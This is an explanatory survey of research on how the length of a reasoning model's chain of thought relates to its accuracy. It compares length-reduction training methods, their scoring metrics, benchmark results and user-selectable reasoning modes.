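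The bell-curve assumption is also questionable. The researchers call it "highly idealized" and tested it on 64 responses to each of several competition problems. When correct and incorrect responses were taken together, one standard test accepted their lengths as normally distributed for only 20.0% of the problems, and a more lenient test did so for 62.9%. When the correct responses vary more in length than all the responses together, the formula has no peak, and SmartThinker falls back on the shortest response, even if that response is wrong.

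Still, SmartThinker's gentler target preserved accuracy better. The SmartThinker paper tested the released ShorterBetter models on three sets of math problems, with four attempts per problem and a cap of 32,768 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter ShorterBetter model averaged 68.3% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the original model and 74.5% for SmartThinker. Its responses were the shortest, averaging 3,491 tokens, compared with 5,382 for SmartThinker.

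Yi and colleagues had reported a gain of 7.1% on math for the same model, with 62.1% fewer tokens. They used different problems, one response per problem, and a cap of about 16,000 tokens. The lower cap probably helped ShorterBetter, since the original model averaged 11,382 tokens on AIME and must have hit the cap on some problems.

### Comparing different questions

Many studies plot accuracy against response length and find that accuracy peaks at a middle length. When the long and short responses come from different questions, this peak is weak evidence of the right length for any one question, because harder questions produce both longer responses and more errors.

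In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model to judge whether a document supports a claim. They sorted its responses to 29,300 examples into ten groups by length. Accuracy was highest in the middle groups. In its shortest responses, the model too readily accepted claims that reused the document's wording, and in its longest, it too often rejected supported claims. Rao and colleagues warn that length is not the cause, since examples that require more evidence also produce longer reasoning.

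In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) tested 15 models on ten kinds of logic and tracking problems. For each combination of model and task, they found that accuracy peaked at a particular reasoning length, which they call the critical length. The models mostly chose the most likely token at every step, which gives one response per problem, so these comparisons also mix problems of different difficulty.

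Lee and colleagues measured two kinds of difficulty. They described each task as a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input, and varied the number of states and moves separately. Checking whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s, for example, takes two states, "even" and "odd", and five moves. Across 11 models, the critical length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of moves but only 0.23 with the number of states. This fits the idea that written reasoning mainly helps with long sequences of dependent steps.

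They also predicted the critical length for new problems and discarded responses that were far from it. Accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 83.8% to 87.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but did not change for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Part of the gain may have come from discarding harder problems along with their unusually long responses.

### Comparing answers to the same question

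Comparing responses of different lengths to the same question controls for question difficulty. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models and ranked each question's responses by length. The table shows which length rank was most accurate.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 4th shortest | 2nd shortest |
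| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 2nd shortest | Shortest |

Accuracy peaked early in every case, and the shortest response was already correct for more than 60% of questions. But responses could not exceed about 8,000 tokens, and the wrong ones on MATH averaged more than 6,000, so many had probably run out of tokens. The cap therefore explains some of the decline among the longest responses.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to each of 30 AIME problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response, and divided each problem's responses into five groups by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. Average accuracy across all problems followed the same pattern after they rescaled each problem's lengths to run from 0 to 1. They later found this pattern in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and gpt-oss-120b.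 It is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of DeepSeek's training, especially since gpt-oss writes much more concisely than R1 and does little of its repeated rechecking.

Accuracy peaked at an intermediate reasoning length only on problems that R1 had a realistic chance of either getting right or getting wrong. When R1 multiplied numbers of up to six digits, it was right at every reasoning length, and with numbers of more than 12 digits it almost always failed. With numbers of 7 to 11 digits, accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer.

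The tendency for shorter responses to be correct more often seems to be specific to reasoning models. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) sampled 100 or more responses per question and compared the average lengths of the right and wrong ones. It found this tendency in reasoning models, but no consistent relationship between length and correctness in other models.

Even these comparisons don't prove that a shorter limit would help. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why the longest responses fail. The model may start on a wrong approach and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer and then wrongly reject it. Stopping earlier would help only in the second case. In the earlier comparison of responses with the same plan, length had almost no effect, which suggests that much of the decline comes from responses that had already gone wrong.

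### Forcing models to think longer

Forcing a model to continue tests the effect of extra tokens more directly. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of three small DeepSeek models, a form of budget forcing. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average thinking length went from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. They capped the reasoning to get the shortest lengths, so part of the initial rise came from no longer cutting arguments short.

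The later fall does show that extra reasoning can harm these models, because the software made them continue when they were ready to finish. But nothing in the problem called for another check, and a model that has seen "Wait" many times may take it as a sign that its answer is wrong. This differs from a model continuing on its own because it has noticed something wrong in its reasoning.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by treating the model's answers as a bell curve whose center lies some distance from the correct answer. Widening the curve at first puts more of it near the correct answer, then spreads it too thinly. In their formula, the best spread is reached when

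variance of the answers + variance of the reward = (distance from the correct answer)².

The answers did become more varied with each "Wait", as this explanation predicts. But a model whose reasoning was becoming less coherent would also give more varied answers, so the measurement doesn't show that the early gains were only luck.

They proposed instead spending the same tokens on several independent responses and taking a majority vote. With 16,000 tokens, this was up to 22% more accurate than extending a single response. The right length for one chain of thought therefore depends partly on how else the tokens could be used.

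Training can also move the point at which more reasoning stops helping, so a peak measured on one model may not hold for another, even on the same question. *The Markovian Thinker* describes Delethink, a method in which a model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software deletes the earlier reasoning, except for the first hundred tokens and the last half of the chunk, so the model has to learn to carry forward what it needs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way to use up to 24,000 tokens kept improving when given more, while an ordinarily trained version leveled off. After further training with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the Delethink model scored 49% on AIME 2024 with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens.

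### How papers score length control

The clearest way to compare two methods is to measure their accuracy at the same token use. In the *SmartThinker* tests of 1.5-billion-parameter models, SmartThinker scored 61.9% with 5,169 tokens, while the competing method ThinkPrune scored 60.95% with 4,802, so SmartThinker led by about one point but used 8% more tokens. A full comparison needs several budgets because the ranking can reverse between budgets, as it does for thinking and non-thinking modes at their crossover budget.

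Many papers instead report the compression rate, the percentage of tokens saved. This average may not show which responses got shorter. When Su, Healey and colleagues trained a model to prefer shorter responses, whether or not they were correct, most of the reduction came from wrong responses, and correct ones became only 10–25% shorter.

A combined score is meant to capture both accuracy and length in one number. Both *ShorterBetter* and *SmartThinker* use the accuracy-efficiency (AE) score:

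AE = share of tokens saved + 3 × relative gain in accuracy,

or, if accuracy falls,

AE = share of tokens saved − 5 × relative loss of accuracy.

The original model scores zero. A method that halves the number of tokens can therefore lose a tenth of its correct answers, going from 90% to 81% accuracy, before its score drops to zero. *SmartThinker* reports results where this happened. LASER-DE-4096 adjusts its length reward to the difficulty of the question.

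| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | AE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B | 60.7% | 9,980 | 0 |
| ShorterBetter 1.5B | 52.3% | 2,327 | 0.07 |
| Original 7B | 73.1% | 8,463 | 0 |
| LASER-DE-4096 7B | 71.0% | 3,809 | 0.41 |
| SmartThinker 7B | 74.5% | 5,382 | 0.43 |

ShorterBetter saved 76.7% of the tokens and lost 13.8% of the correct answers, so its score is 0.767 − 5 × 0.138, or 0.077. By this measure, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved even though its accuracy fell by 8.4 points. The two trained 7-billion-parameter models have almost the same score, although one lost 2.1 points and the other gained 1.4. The weights of 3 and 5 reflect how the researchers chose to trade accuracy against tokens, and a user who weighs them differently could rank the methods differently.

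Some papers also use another language model to label the steps that remain after training. Yi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort each sentence into one of five categories. After training, the share of reasoning tokens in steps that appear directly in the final solution rose by 15.6 percentage points, while the share in checking and self-correction fell by 14.1 points. They describe this as more confident, streamlined reasoning, but less checking is an improvement only if the lost checks were useless.

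The labels also depend heavily on the judge. *SmartThinker* reused the *ShorterBetter* prompt with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge and found that checking took up only 2.73% of its original model's reasoning. In *ShorterBetter*, checking must have taken up at least 14.1% for the reported drop to be possible. The models differed in size but came from the same family, so the two judges probably separated the categories differently.

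Yi and colleagues' other measure is easier to interpret. They had the judge find where the correct answer first appeared, then calculated the share of the response that came after it. Training reduced this share by 15 to 20 percentage points on four sets of math problems. They counted only questions that both models answered correctly, so the measure leaves out any harm training did on the other questions.

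### Testing for too much and too little

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can be brief on easy questions and thorough on hard ones. The easy set has 1,327 general questions, such as how many centimeters are in a meter, and 133 simple math problems. A language model wrote the general questions, and the researchers kept only those that it then answered the same way all eight times. The hard set has 550 puzzles and 60 competition math problems. For this set, the researchers chose tasks on which a small Qwen3 model with thinking beat a much larger one without thinking by more than 10 points.

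On the easy set, a correct answer earns 1 point with no thinking tokens, 0.5 with 500, and nothing with 1,000 or more. On the hard set, only accuracy counts. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × easy score × hard score ÷ (easy score + hard score).

This stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a model can't make up for failing one half by excelling at the other. The table shows six of the 33 models and modes tested.

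| Model | Easy: accuracy | Easy: thinking tokens | Easy: score | Hard: accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 95.9% | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 93.2% | 1,307 | 21.7 | 19.8% | 20.7 |
| Magistral Small | 95.7% | 3,303 | 6.4 | 42.9% | 11.2 |

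Qwen3-8B got nearly the same combined score in both modes, for opposite reasons. A combined score can also favor the less accurate model. The DeepSeek model scored higher than Magistral even though it was less accurate on the easy questions and solved fewer than half as many of the hard ones. A user who cares mostly about hard problems would want Magistral.

The thinking-token count includes only text that a model marks as thinking, so non-thinking models have a count of zero even if they write out their working in the answer. The benchmark therefore gives a fair comparison of brevity between two thinking models, but not between a thinking model and a non-thinking one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is more useful for understanding the scoring method than for assessing current models.

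### Estimating the length or letting the user choose

A developer can train a model to adapt its reasoning length to each question or let users choose how much reasoning they want. *ORBIT* (Liang, Bai et al., 2026) argues for user choice because nobody can reliably estimate the minimum reasoning a question needs. It compares the task to finding a string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string. No program can calculate this length for every string.

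The comparison rules out a perfect method for every question, but a developer needs only estimates that are good enough on average. File compression is similarly useful even though no compressor can always find the shortest program.

Their practical objections are stronger. Adaptive methods sometimes cut reasoning on questions that need more of it and keep too much on easy ones. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues similarly found that methods meant to improve this balance often improved results on one half of their benchmark but worsened them on the other. Adaptive training also fixes in advance how many extra tokens a gain in accuracy is worth, although one user may want a quick draft and another the best possible answer.

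ORBIT gives one model four modes, which the user selects through the prompt. The researchers first train with a generous token limit, then halve it repeatedly and save a version of the model at each stage. They average the weights of these versions, then train the resulting model to imitate the appropriate version in each mode. They also tried training all four modes together after the first stage, but the upper three modes became nearly identical.

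The table gives accuracy and average tokens for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column averages five sets of math, science and general questions.

| Mode | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.1%, 18,300 | 74.4%, 4,400 | 70.3%, 15,800 |
| Low | 46.8%, 3,800 | 71.7%, 1,100 | 54.0%, 2,700 |
| Mid | 61.0%, 7,500 | 72.8%, 1,900 | 61.4%, 5,300 |
| High | 69.2%, 11,000 | 73.5%, 2,800 | 66.2%, 8,000 |
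| Extra high | 78.2%, 17,400 | 74.5%, 5,400 | 71.7%, 13,500 |

A user can apply the price standard to these figures. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, moving from low to mid pays off on average if a correct answer is worth more than about 3.5 cents. The threshold rises to 5.6 cents for moving from mid to high and 10 cents for high to extra high. But the gains vary widely between tasks. Going from low to extra high adds 31.4 points on AIME and only 2.8 on MMLU-Pro, so a user who sends both kinds of question still has to guess which mode each one needs.

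*SmartThinker* can be used even if the minimum length is unknowable, because it needs only a rough target for each training question, which it recalculates as the model changes. Starting from the same Qwen3 model as ORBIT, it cut tokens by 48% on MATH-500, where accuracy went from 97.0% to 96.6%, and by 36% on AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 71.7%. ORBIT's extra-high mode also kept its accuracy on AIME 2025 but saved only about 5% of the tokens. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different starting scores for the same model, but it suggests that some tokens can be saved without losing accuracy, so users would not have to choose between the two.

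Models seem to adapt their reasoning length to difficulty least well on questions they are likely to get wrong. Su, Healey and colleagues found that DeepScaleR used more tokens on somewhat harder MATH questions, averaging 1,691 on those that both of their models always got right and 2,833 on those that only DeepScaleR always got right. But on questions that both models always got wrong, it averaged 5,846, fewer than the 6,646 it used on those that only the other model always got wrong. It may have failed to identify the hardest questions, or it may have had nothing further to try, in which case more tokens would have been wasted.

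The two approaches can also work together. ORBIT's low mode used more than three times as many tokens on AIME as on MMLU-Pro, although the user's instruction was the same. The user chooses a mode based on how much accuracy they will give up to save tokens, and the model still adjusts its reasoning length to the question.
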